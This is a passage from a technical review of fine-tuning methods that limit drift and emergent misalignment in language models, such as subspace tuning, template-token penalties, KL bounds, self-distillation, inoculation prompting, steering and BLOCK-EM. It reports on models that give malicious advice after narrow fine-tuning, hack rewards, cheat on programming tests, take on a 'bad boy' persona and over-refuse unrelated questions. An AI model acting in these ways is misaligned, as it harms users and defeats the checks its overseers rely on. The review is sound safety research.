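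(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ).

The first factor removes any part of the update that writes to a protected output direction, and the second removes any part that reads from a protected input direction. By default, the method protects 99% of the directions. In a square matrix of width 4,096, this leaves 41 free directions on each side, so the update has 1,681 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Rectangular matrices give the update more freedom.

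The projection has to be applied to the optimiser's final update, not to the gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each weight's gradient separately, which moves part of a projected gradient back into the protected directions. Chavan and colleagues demonstrated this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on eight short facts, such as the capital of France. Without a constraint, the loss on four unrelated sentences rose by 13.0 nats per token. Projecting the gradient cut the rise to 0.72, but 69% of the weight change still fell in protected directions. Projecting the final update cut the rise to 0.13, and none of the weight change fell in protected directions.

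In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked reasoning in science, finance, pathology and medicine, one subject at a time. They measured accuracy on the new subject and on five tests of earlier abilities, including programming and following instructions. One variant recomputes the protected directions from the current weights every 10 steps, which lets the model change more.

| Training | New subject, average of four | Earlier abilities |
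|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8% | 37.6% |
| Subspace tuning, fixed directions | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Subspace tuning, recomputed every 10 steps | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| Self-distillation | 80.1% | 60.3% |
| Self-distillation with subspace tuning, recomputed | 80.2% | 78.9% |

Sculpting and OPLoRA, two earlier methods that protect the strongest directions, kept earlier abilities at 54.9% and 63.1% with their developers' recommended settings. OPLoRA protects at most 128 directions by default, and did much better when it protected 99% of the directions.

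The averages overstate how well the fixed version learned, because nearly all of its gain came from science, where accuracy rose from 60.2% to 80.1%. In pathology and medicine it finished slightly below the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning also did unusually severe damage, with programming accuracy at 0% after the medical data. Chavan and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods without tuning it for each, and they acknowledge that the best rate may differ. Rofin and colleagues' results suggest that smaller steps would have narrowed the gap.

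The benefit also depends on the model. After five passes through the science data with subspace tuning, Qwen3-1.7B lost 8.0 points of earlier ability, while the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions lost only 0.9. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length before answering, subspace tuning halved the loss from training on tool use, from 11.3 points to 5.6. It did not reduce the loss from training on science, which was 5.7 points against 5.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the effect may come from how few directions remain free rather than from which ones, and freeing a random 1% of the directions would test that.

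Subspace tuning reduced drift, measured as KL(base || tuned) on the encyclopaedia text of WikiText-2, by a factor of two to four across model sizes and training recipes. Encyclopaedia text is a strange choice for measuring drift in a chat model, since it contains no requests to answer or refuse. Users would be more likely to notice a change in response length. Ordinary fine-tuning of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers that contained no reasoning sharply shortened its responses, while subspace tuning kept them close to their original length. Self-distillation made the model refer to a "reference solution" that the prompt never contained, and adding subspace tuning made this much rarer.

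Chavan and colleagues also compared their method with a KL(tuned || base) penalty, at coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. After training on finance, the score on earlier abilities was 23.6% without the penalty and 23.2%, 21.3% and 10.6% with it, while accuracy on finance fell from 73.4% to 66.0%. After training on science, the score on earlier abilities was between 60% and 65% at all three coefficients. They conclude that KL regularisation does not prevent forgetting, which is too broad a claim because they computed the penalty on the task's own responses and not on anchor prompts. It is still odd that the strongest penalty did the most damage in finance, since limiting the divergence should at worst have prevented learning.

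Subspace tuning adds about 1.5% to the time of each training step. Recomputing the directions every 10 steps raises the added time to 37.6%, or 4.7% if eight processors share the work. The reported tests cover capability and response style but not misalignment, so they don't show whether bad advice would still spread through the free directions.

### Holding the chat template in place

Token-regularised fine-tuning addresses misalignment directly and restricts the model at only a few positions in the text. Chat software wraps every question in the same template. A prefix before the question usually contains a default system prompt and a marker that opens the user's turn, and a postfix after it opens the assistant's turn. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that fine-tuning can attach the new behaviour to these shared tokens instead of to the subject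 of the question, so the behaviour would appear on any subject.

To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on wrong financial advice, then asked general questions and had GPT-5 score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. First they replaced ten random tokens in one part of the prompt with tokens that have similar embeddings. Changing the prefix raised Qwen's average score from 39.7 to 73.2 and Llama's from 40.8 to 65.5. Changing the question had almost no effect on average.

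The second test is more direct. A transformer processes each token using stored vectors, called keys and values, from earlier tokens. A token's vectors depend only on the text up to that point, so the prefix's vectors are the same for every question. Zhao and colleagues replaced the prefix's vectors in the misaligned model with those from the original model and left everything else as fine-tuning had made it. General scores rose to 86.5 for Qwen and 90.4 for Llama. Llama's score on financial questions also rose, from 22.8 to 70.0, so the prefix evidently carried much of its bad financial advice as well as the spread of that advice to other subjects.

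The hypothesis fits some models better than others. In Qwen3-8B, which has no default system prompt, replacing the prefix vectors did not help, but replacing the postfix vectors did. Qwen2.5 and Llama also became misaligned when trained without a prefix, and replacing the postfix vectors reversed most of the misalignment. The postfix evidence is weaker because those tokens come after the question and normally carry information about it. The replacement vectors come from an empty question, so they lack that information. The broader claim that some shared token carries the behaviour is also hard to refute, because all chat prompts share some tokens.

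The training method adds a penalty on changes to the keys k and values v at the chosen template positions:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · average of ( ‖k − k₀‖²/‖k₀‖² + ‖v − v₀‖²/‖v₀‖² ),

where k₀ and v₀ are the original model's vectors. The average runs over the chosen positions and all layers. Dividing by the original size stops layers with large vectors from dominating. For the prefix, the program can compute k₀ and v₀ once and reuse them for every example, so the method needs neither anchor prompts nor a second pass through the base model at each step.

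The fullest comparison used Llama-3.1-8B trained on wrong legal advice. As in Turner and colleagues' work, the aim was for the model to give bad advice on the training subject and behave well elsewhere, so the ideal result is a high score on general questions and a low score on legal questions.

| Method | General questions | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.5 | 13.3 |
| Mixing in good advice on other subjects | 64.1 | 15.3 |
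| KL penalty on the task data | 66.5 | 19.5 |
| KL penalty on the good advice | 68.8 | 20.3 |
| Penalty on the prefix | 85.6 | 27.7 |
| Penalty on all input tokens | 91.5 | 76.9 |

Holding the prefix gave much better general behaviour, but the model learned the legal task somewhat less well. Holding all the input tokens mostly prevented it from learning the task, which suggests that the method works because it leaves the question's tokens free. Across four models and four subjects, the prefix penalty beat mixing in 15 of 16 comparisons on a combined score for general behaviour and task learning.

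The margin over the KL penalty is less certain. Zhao and colleagues used KL(base || tuned), which constrains new malicious behaviour more weakly than KL(tuned || base). They also report that coefficients as large as those Turner and colleagues used stopped their models from learning the task, although Turner and colleagues' best model learned it. Different models, anchors and training settings could explain the disagreement.

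The prefix penalty also limits drift unrelated to malice. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned to answer factual questions with a single name, its answers to general questions averaged only 17 words. With the penalty, they averaged 187 words, while its factual answers stayed at two words. When Qwen2.5-7B learned to refuse financial questions, it also refused 91% of unrelated ones. The penalty reduced this to 47%, so a behaviour can still spread widely when the prefix stays close to its original state. A developer also has to find out which tokens carry the behaviour in a given model. For Qwen3-8B, these were the postfix tokens, and penalising them raised general scores from about 47 to between 67 and 73, still far from full recovery.

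## What a small divergence does and does not guarantee

The methods described so far all try to keep a fine-tuned model close to its base, by one measure or another. Whether this protects anyone depends on three premises:

1. The base model behaves acceptably.
2. Two models that diverge only slightly behave alike.
3. Divergence on the prompts where the developer measured it represents divergence on all other prompts.

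### Is the base model acceptable?

Staying close to a base model preserves its faults, as with the version of GPT-4o that suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn of this risk in their own method, which trains a model partly on answers from its earlier checkpoints. If the base model is harmful or biased, those answers can pass on that behaviour.

Tests of the base model can only rule out behaviours that occur above a certain rate. If none of 1,000 sampled answers is malicious, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Many products could tolerate that rate, but fine-tuning can make a rare behaviour common with very little divergence from the base model.

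### How far a behaviour can change

Pinsker's inequality, which earlier gave a limit for single tokens, also applies to whole responses. For any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, such as being in French or being malicious,

|rate in tuned model − rate in base model| ≤ √(KL/2),

where KL is in nats per response and can run in either direction. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models to write less, uses the inequality to limit how much accuracy the training can cost.

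By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 nats per response means that no behaviour's probability can change by more than √(0.02/2) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. If the 0.02 is instead an average per token, a 200-token response has a total divergence of 4 nats, and the resulting limit of 141 percentage points rules nothing out. The inequality stops being informative at 2 nats per response, where the limit reaches 100 percentage points. If Qwen3-8B's divergence of 0.03 on ordinary conversations is a per-token average, the total would reach 2 nats after 67 tokens.

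A limit of 10 points is also of little use for rare harms, because nobody would release a chat model that is malicious in 10% of its answers. The true limit is tighter, and we can find it by classing each answer as either malicious or other, as in the insecure-code example, and solving for the highest malicious rate that a given KL(tuned || base) allows.

| Rate in base model | Highest rate at 0.02 nats | Pinsker's limit at 0.02 nats | Highest rate at 0.15 nats | Pinsker's limit at 0.15 nats |
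|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 10.1% | 5.1% | 27.5% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 11.0% | 10.2% | 28.4% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 20.0% | 29.7% | 37.4% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 76.7% | 77.4% |

Even the tighter limit allows large relative increases. Raising a behaviour from 0.1% to 5% needs only

0.05 ln(0.05/0.001) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.999) = 0.196 − 0.048 ≈ 0.15 nats per response.

Over 200 tokens, that averages less than 0.001 nats per token, and most developers would consider two such models nearly identical. KL(base || tuned) for the same change is only 0.05 nats. To guarantee that the behaviour's rate cannot double from 0.1%, a developer would have to keep KL(tuned || base) below 0.0004 nats per response, and almost any useful fine-tuning will probably exceed that.

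These worst cases assume that the harmful behaviour accounts for all of the divergence. Usually, changes in wording and format account for much of it. A large divergence therefore doesn't prove harm, but a small one is only weak evidence of safety when the harmful behaviour is rare in the base model.

Khan and colleagues state a looser bound, √(2KL), which allows a change of 20 points at 0.02 nats and any change at all at 0.5 nats. Both bounds are correct. Theirs is twice as large because they add the probability that some responses gain to the equal probability that others lose.

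The divergence can also be small on average but large on a few prompts. An average of 0.02 nats per response could mean 2 nats on one prompt in 100 and zero on the rest. Pinsker's inequality still limits the change in a behaviour's overall rate to 10 percentage points, but it gives no limit for the prompt with 2 nats.

### Predicting forgetting from the new task

A developer can't measure divergence on every prompt users might write. Shenfeld and colleagues asked whether divergence on the new task alone predicts what a model will forget elsewhere.

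They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained many models by supervised fine-tuning and many by reinforcement learning, using the same prompts for both methods and a range of training settings. The supervised answers came from DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including programming, common sense and following instructions.

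At the best trade-offs each method achieved, reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the other scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics. Supervised training on chemistry had the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not help.

The experiment on what predicts forgetting used a small three-layer network because it needed far more runs than were feasible with language models. The network first learned to classify 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. It was then fine-tuned on digits alone, and forgetting was measured as the accuracy it lost on clothing. For the digits, any number of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. Many different networks could therefore be perfect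 at the task, just as language models can word a correct answer in many different ways.

They used about 500 runs per method to fit a curve relating forgetting to each candidate predictor. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base \|\| tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned \|\| base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task (the largest change in any behaviour's rate) | 0.80 |
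| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Activation change, squared distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The weak result for Fisher weighting is surprising, because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the old task, where it should approximate the divergence that matters. The approximation holds only for small changes, which may explain the result. The result for activations is a reason for caution about methods such as LDIFS, which assume that keeping activations close to their original values will preserve behaviour.

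In the language models, the R² between KL(base || tuned) and forgetting was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower value to noise in estimating divergence and accuracy. That may be right, but 0.71 is the more relevant figure for anyone fine-tuning a chat model, and with that fit some models could forget much more or less than their divergence suggests.

### Is it really the divergence?

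Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in more than how far they move a model, so Shenfeld and colleagues ran several controls. In the digit problem, they calculated the perfect labels closest to the original network's own answers, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. These results are strong evidence that the target distribution matters more than the training algorithm.

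Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Another control experiment compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate these two features.

| Method | Whose answers | Learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning) | The model's own | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model's own | No |
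| SimPO | Other models' | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Other models' | No |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to sampling answers from the current model and training only on the correct ones. It behaved like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which both used the model's own answers, reached the same accuracy as the other two methods with much less divergence. At least on this task, the advantage therefore comes from on-policy data, not from learning from mistakes.

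If a developer samples answers from a model and discards the wrong ones, the remaining answers keep their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the model, with the model as the second argument. The divergence is −ln p, where p is the model's success rate on the prompt. If the base model is right a quarter of the time, the closest model that is always right has a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. DeepSeek's correct answers are also written in DeepSeek's style, so training on them moves the model further than correctness requires.

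The formula also implies that no method can teach a model an unfamiliar task while keeping it close to the base model on that task. If the base model is right only one time in 100, the closest perfect model is 4.61 nats away, past the point where Pinsker's inequality is informative.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that repeated reinforcement-learning updates converge to the closest perfect model, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. The proof concerns KL(tuned || base), but their best predictor of forgetting was KL(base || tuned). This mismatch probably matters little, since both directions predicted forgetting well in the digit problem.

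### What new-task divergence leaves out

Khan and colleagues also found that models that diverged more on the new task's prompts forgot more. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on a science test outside the training tasks fell from 80.5% to 42.7% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 80.2% after GRPO. Their own method collects answers to the training prompts from ten checkpoints of a supervised run, then trains a fresh copy of the model on a mixture of those answers and the original ones. It kept accuracy at 79.2% without needing a reward.

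Shenfeld and colleagues offer their √(2KL) bound as the explanation, but the bound applies to divergence on the test prompts, and they measured divergence on the training task. The mathematics doesn't connect the two, and they acknowledge that they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts older abilities. The link is an observed pattern that could fail for other kinds of task or behaviour.

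Neither group tested whether new-task divergence predicts misalignment, such as malicious answers to unrelated questions. The invented example of bad medical advice shows how this prediction could fail, because the narrow and general changes diverged equally on medical prompts. In Turner and colleagues' real models, the two changes did diverge by different amounts on those prompts, which is encouraging. But Vennemeyer and colleagues' penalty on mathematics prompts did not make the model harder to jailbreak.

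### Self-distillation without an explicit penalty

On-policy training normally needs a reward, but many tasks have no reliable way to score an answer. On-policy self-distillation instead uses the model as its own teacher.

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary prompt, and the model, acting as the student, writes an answer.
2. A second copy, the teacher, sees the same prompt with something extra, such as a worked solution or an instruction.
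3. Both copies assign next-token probabilities at every position of the student's answer.
4. The training program updates the student to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

After training, the student should respond to the plain prompt as the teacher responds to that prompt with extra material added. The loss doesn't compare the student with the base model on the plain prompt. But if the teacher's weights stay frozen at their starting values, the student is still trained to match the base model's behaviour on the prompt with the extra material.

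In *CRISP*, the extra material is an instruction to solve the problem concisely. The paper bounds the student's distance from the base model on the training prompts, measured by total variation, as

distance ≤ √(ε/2) + γ,

where ε is the divergence that remains between student and teacher, and γ is how much the instruction changes the base model's answers. An instruction that changes little can't move the student far, provided the student learns to match the teacher. The bound requires a frozen teacher, however, and *CRISP* normally copies the student's new weights into the teacher every 50 steps. After that, the target itself has moved.

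How often the teacher is refreshed affects both response length and accuracy. At step 99, with its teacher still frozen, Qwen3-8B wrote 18% fewer tokens on a set of mathematics problems and scored 95.1%, compared with 95.7% originally. Refreshing the teacher every 50 steps increased the reduction to 32% with no loss of accuracy. Refreshing it at every step made training collapse, and accuracy fell to 60.8%.

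After training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B fell from 61.5% to 58.3% on graduate-level science questions, although the paper claims that this training left general abilities within about one point of the base model. The model also lost 11.6 points on one mathematics competition with a blunter instruction.

A version called self-distillation fine-tuning gives the teacher the correct response. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on tool use. With self-distillation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on five general tests stayed at 65.98%, but its tool-use score fell from 52.57% to 35.05%, so it stayed close to the base model without learning the task. Qwen3-8B-Base learned the task, but its general average fell to 59.09%, below the 60.75% from ordinary fine-tuning, because its instruction-following score fell from 40.76% to 17.12%. On the other four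 tests, self-distillation did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Drift caused by the teacher

In self-distillation, the student writes the text but the teacher decides which tokens become more likely. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, prove that this can add drift that the task doesn't require. Take the teacher's distribution over answers, and compare it with the distribution closest to the base model that has the same success rate. Then

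KL(teacher || base) = KL(closest || base) + KL(teacher || closest).

The last term is the excess, and it is zero only if the teacher matches the closest distribution. Suppose the base model is right half the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two formats. The closest model that is always right keeps the even split, and its divergence from the base is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the teacher is also always right but has seen a solution in one format and uses that format 90% of the time, its divergence is 1.06 nats, and the extra 0.37 nats comes from its preference for that format.

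One set of experiments compared GRPO with a form of self-distillation whose teacher sees a solution or feedback on the student's attempt. The experiments trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. With a frozen teacher, self-distillation at first raised the competition mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, and the tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. With a teacher that gradually followed the student, scores fell to near zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

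The experiments support the theorem only loosely. The theorem compares distributions with equal success rates, but self-distillation had learned more mathematics than GRPO, and a higher success rate itself requires more divergence. Wang and colleagues also focused on drift in the weights and in embeddings of the responses, rather than KL divergence from the base. The collapse is still a serious problem for the claim that on-policy data is enough to prevent forgetting.

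In their results on single tasks, self-distillation on mathematics lowered scores on graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, while many tasks closer to the training data or very far from it improved. They suggest that the most vulnerable tasks are close enough to the training data for training to affect them but too different to benefit. If so, a developer who measures divergence only on the training task, or only on prompts completely unlike it, could miss the worst damage.

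Averaging the trained weights with the originals takes little compute, and it raised the score on the science questions from 58.7% to 62.3%, near the starting value of 62.9%. However, the model lost some of what it had gained in mathematics.

### Choosing what the teacher sees

Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, varied the extra material given to the teacher and kept the rest of the training fixed. They trained 27 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets covering logical deduction, questions that need several facts, and hard mathematics. The teacher was frozen in every run and received a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rewording of the question. A larger model wrote some of this material, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the rest, with or without a check against the right answer.

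KL(tuned || base) on held-out questions from the same dataset ranged from 0.02 nats per token, for reworded mathematics questions, to 4.10, for worked solutions to the deduction problems. Part of that range reflects differences between the datasets, but with the dataset and the material's author fixed, the largest divergence was still typically 7.2 times the smallest. When only the author changed, the ratio was typically 1.4. A frozen teacher therefore doesn't ensure a small divergence, because the divergence depends heavily on what the developer shows the teacher.

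The adapters' ranking by divergence per token was almost unrelated to their ranking by divergence per response. The adapter with 4.10 nats per token gave answers averaging five tokens, for a total of 20.6 nats. An adapter for mathematics had 0.09 nats per token but averaged 553 tokens per answer, for a total of 40.4 nats. Both totals are far too large for Pinsker's inequality to give an informative bound, yet average accuracy on five general tests changed by at most 3.0 points for any of the 27 adapters.

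Divergence predicted forgetting much less well here than in Shenfeld and colleagues' work. Its rank correlation with the change in general accuracy was −0.19 when measured per token and −0.48 when measured per response. These results challenge the idea that divergence on the new task is a good proxy for changes elsewhere, but they don't refute it, because there was little forgetting to predict, the adapters came from three different tasks, and each condition had only one training run. Divergence can probably distinguish severe forgetting from mild forgetting, but it probably can't rank models that have all forgotten little.

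### KL penalties in current reinforcement learning

According to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, the first work to use reinforcement learning from human feedback on language models set a target divergence and adjusted the KL penalty's coefficient, β, to reach it. Each update changed β by up to 2%, raising it when the model was too far from the base and lowering it when the model was too close. Later recipes mostly use a small constant β.

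Many recipes for reasoning models dropped the penalty so that the model would learn faster. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi's K2 to K3 models among those trained without one. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out. He suggests that the penalty matters less when a program can check the answers, since a model has fewer ways to exploit such a check than to exploit a learned reward model.

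Developers have turned to a different gap, between the copy of the model that wrote an answer and the copy being trained. In long tasks with many steps, the first copy may be several updates behind the second, and the two may run on software that computes slightly different probabilities. Newer methods ignore tokens on which the copies disagree too much. This keeps each update reliable but doesn't limit how far the model can move from its base over thousands of updates.

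Without a penalty, only on-policy training's tendency to stay close to the base model limits divergence, and that tendency depends on the reward. o3-mini still developed a "bad boy" persona when reinforcement learning rewarded insecure code. Even a model that a penalty has brought to a narrow solution may not stay there once the penalty is removed, as Turner and colleagues found.

### When closeness is enough

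A small divergence gives the most assurance about common behaviours and general abilities. If the base model is good at French and the divergence is well below 2 nats per response on French prompts, the tuned model can't have lost much of its French. When the developer has measured divergence only on the new task, the assurance depends on the regularity Shenfeld and colleagues found, which is reliable enough for choosing between training methods but not for certifying a model.

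The guarantee from a small divergence is weakest for rare and serious harms, where a safe limit would be too tight to allow any learning. Direct testing works better for these harms. If fine-tuning raises the rate of malicious answers from 0.1% to 5%, the divergence may be only 0.15 nats, but a sample of 100 answers from the fine-tuned model would include at least one malicious answer more than 99% of the time. The developer only has to test the right prompts and recognise the harm.

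## Methods aimed at one unwanted persona or trait

A developer who knows which harm to look for can also train against it directly and leave the rest of the model free to change. Five methods take this approach. Developers use them when the model would otherwise learn something unwanted from the training data along with something useful.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering uses a persona vector to push a model towards the unwanted trait during training. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

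1. A model answers questions designed to bring out the trait, once under instructions to show it ("evil", for example) and once under instructions to show its opposite.
2. A second model discards the answers that don't follow the instructions.
3. The developer runs the model that will be fine-tuned on both sets of answers and averages its activations over the response tokens. The persona vector v is the average for the trait minus the average for its opposite.
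4. During fine-tuning, the program replaces the activations h at one or more layers with h + εv, where ε sets the strength.
5. After training, the developer leaves v out.

"Persona Vectors", the paper that introduced the method, tested it on data that normally made fine-tuned models evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. Adding the vector during fine-tuning limited all three traits with little or no loss on MMLU. Subtracting it after fine-tuning also suppressed the traits but lowered the model's MMLU score.

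A follow-up experiment used a harmless task to compare steering after fine-tuning with steering during it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also invented more answers to other questions. Either kind of steering could bring invented answers back to their original level. At the strength this required, subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%, while adding the vector during fine-tuning reduced accuracy only to 79%.

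### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer fine-tunes the model as usual, but with training prompts that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait. The developer removes this instruction after training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrate this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated chat prompts. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the tuned model answered chat prompts in English, still often in capitals. When the system prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary letters. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn the capitals less well, but this didn't happen with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

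Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model. Suppose the original model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9 nats. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.90, the loss is only 0.1 nats, and making the model more inclined to Spanish in general would reduce it very little. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn those. In support, they taught a model invented associations, such as that "Alice" answers in capitals. Inoculation prompts that relied on an association worked only after the model had learned it.

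The same method works on emergent misalignment. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it for three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how answers are graded) and eccentric tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still showed the narrow behaviour without the prompt. A prompt that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention the flaws in the code gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

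Anthropic describes a similar form of inoculation for models that learn to cheat on programming tests, in which every training prompt encourages the cheating. Riché and colleagues cite a later result in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the trait during training instead of supplying it. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. With the paper's first way of finding directions, it works as follows.

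1. Fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way, and record how its activations differ from the base model's.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions that account for most of the difference.
3. Read the texts that score highest and lowest along each direction, and select the directions that represent an unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the base model again, this time removing those directions from its activations. For a direction v of length one, this replaces h with h − (h·v)v. It also removes the part of the gradient that lies along v.
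5. Use the resulting model normally, with nothing removed.

The second way of finding directions uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features drawn from many thousands. In models trained on insecure code, some of the directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrecy. Removing the directions found by principal component analysis reduced misalignment by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models still wrote insecure code. The Qwen model was much less misaligned than models that had learned to write equally insecure code from fewer examples, so slower learning does not fully explain the reduction.

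The researchers also tried tasks in which every training example contained a misleading clue. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted the grammar of a sentence, but in training the right pronoun always matched a stereotype about the profession mentioned. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to follow the stereotype, so it chose the wrong pronoun when the test reversed the pattern. Ablation raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% on some of these tasks but failed on others, including one where they couldn't find separate features for two closely related points of grammar.

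### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues supply the trait through a LoRA adapter.

1. Train an inoculation adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the task data.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and keep the second one.

For the test with dangerous sports advice in French, the inoculation adapter was trained on ordinary chat questions with egregiously misaligned answers. The combined model was therefore already malicious before training on the sports advice, and the second adapter mainly had to learn the French. With this method, the tuned model was less misaligned than with inoculation prompting and used about as much French.

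The frozen adapter's benefit depends on what it was trained on. Fine-tuning with a random adapter of the same size had about the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning, while an adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped somewhat, but much less than one trained on the unwanted trait. The adapter's training data didn't have to resemble the task, since adapters trained on a different set of questions worked about as well as those trained on the task's own.

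On average over nine tests, the method strongly suppressed unwanted traits but retained less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. Two variants with trainable gates, which control how strongly the frozen adapter acts on each token, retained more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The confidence intervals are wide enough that other tests could change the ranking.

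### BLOCK-EM

*BLOCK-EM* adds a penalty on a few internal features. To choose them, it first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until the model was broadly misaligned. It then used a sparse autoencoder on the model's 20th layer to find the features whose activity had changed most. A feature passed if applying its change to the base model caused misalignment and reversing the change in the misaligned model repaired it. *BLOCK-EM* kept 20 features that passed without making too many answers incoherent.

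They then trained a fresh copy of the base model with the loss

cross-entropy + λ · average of [ Σ₊ max(0, z_tuned − z_base)² + Σ₋ max(0, z_base − z_tuned)² ],

where z is a feature's activity at a token of the training answer. The first sum covers features that rise with misalignment, and the second covers those that fall. If a feature of the first kind has an activity of 2.0 in the base model, a rise to 2.5 adds 0.25 before multiplication by λ, and a fall to 1.5 adds nothing.

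Ordinary fine-tuning on the financial advice made 40% of answers to general questions misaligned. A λ of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a λ of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Training only the layers up to the 20th gave a better result, with misalignment falling from 38% to 3% and almost no added incoherence. The same 20 features also worked for other training data. Across six subjects, including health advice and vulnerable code, a λ of 13,000 reduced misalignment by an average of 93% and task performance by about 4%.

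Penalising random features had little or no effect, so the result depends on which features are penalised. The test was also demanding because the task itself was to give bad advice, so a method that suppressed all harmful behaviour would have failed.

### Why adding and removing a trait can both suppress it

A model becomes less evil both when training adds an evil direction and when training removes one. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the base model's own activation along the direction is 1, and the training data fit best when the total activation is 5.

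| Intervention during training | Total at the start | Model's own activation after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 |
| Add 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Add 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Subtract 3 | −2 | 8 |
| Remove the direction | 0 | 1 |

If fitting the data requires an increase of 4 along the direction, adding 4 supplies all of it, and training leaves the model's own activation unchanged. Adding 6 overshoots, and training compensates by pushing the activation below its original value. Removing the direction holds the total at zero, so changing the activation along it can't improve the fit, and training has to fit the data in some other way. This helps if the model learns a narrow skill instead, but it could also find a second direction with the same harmful effect.

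Steering a model away from evil during training, as in the "subtract" row, can make it more misaligned because training compensates for the steering. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which this method raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. They used a single run of each kind, on one 7-billion-parameter model.

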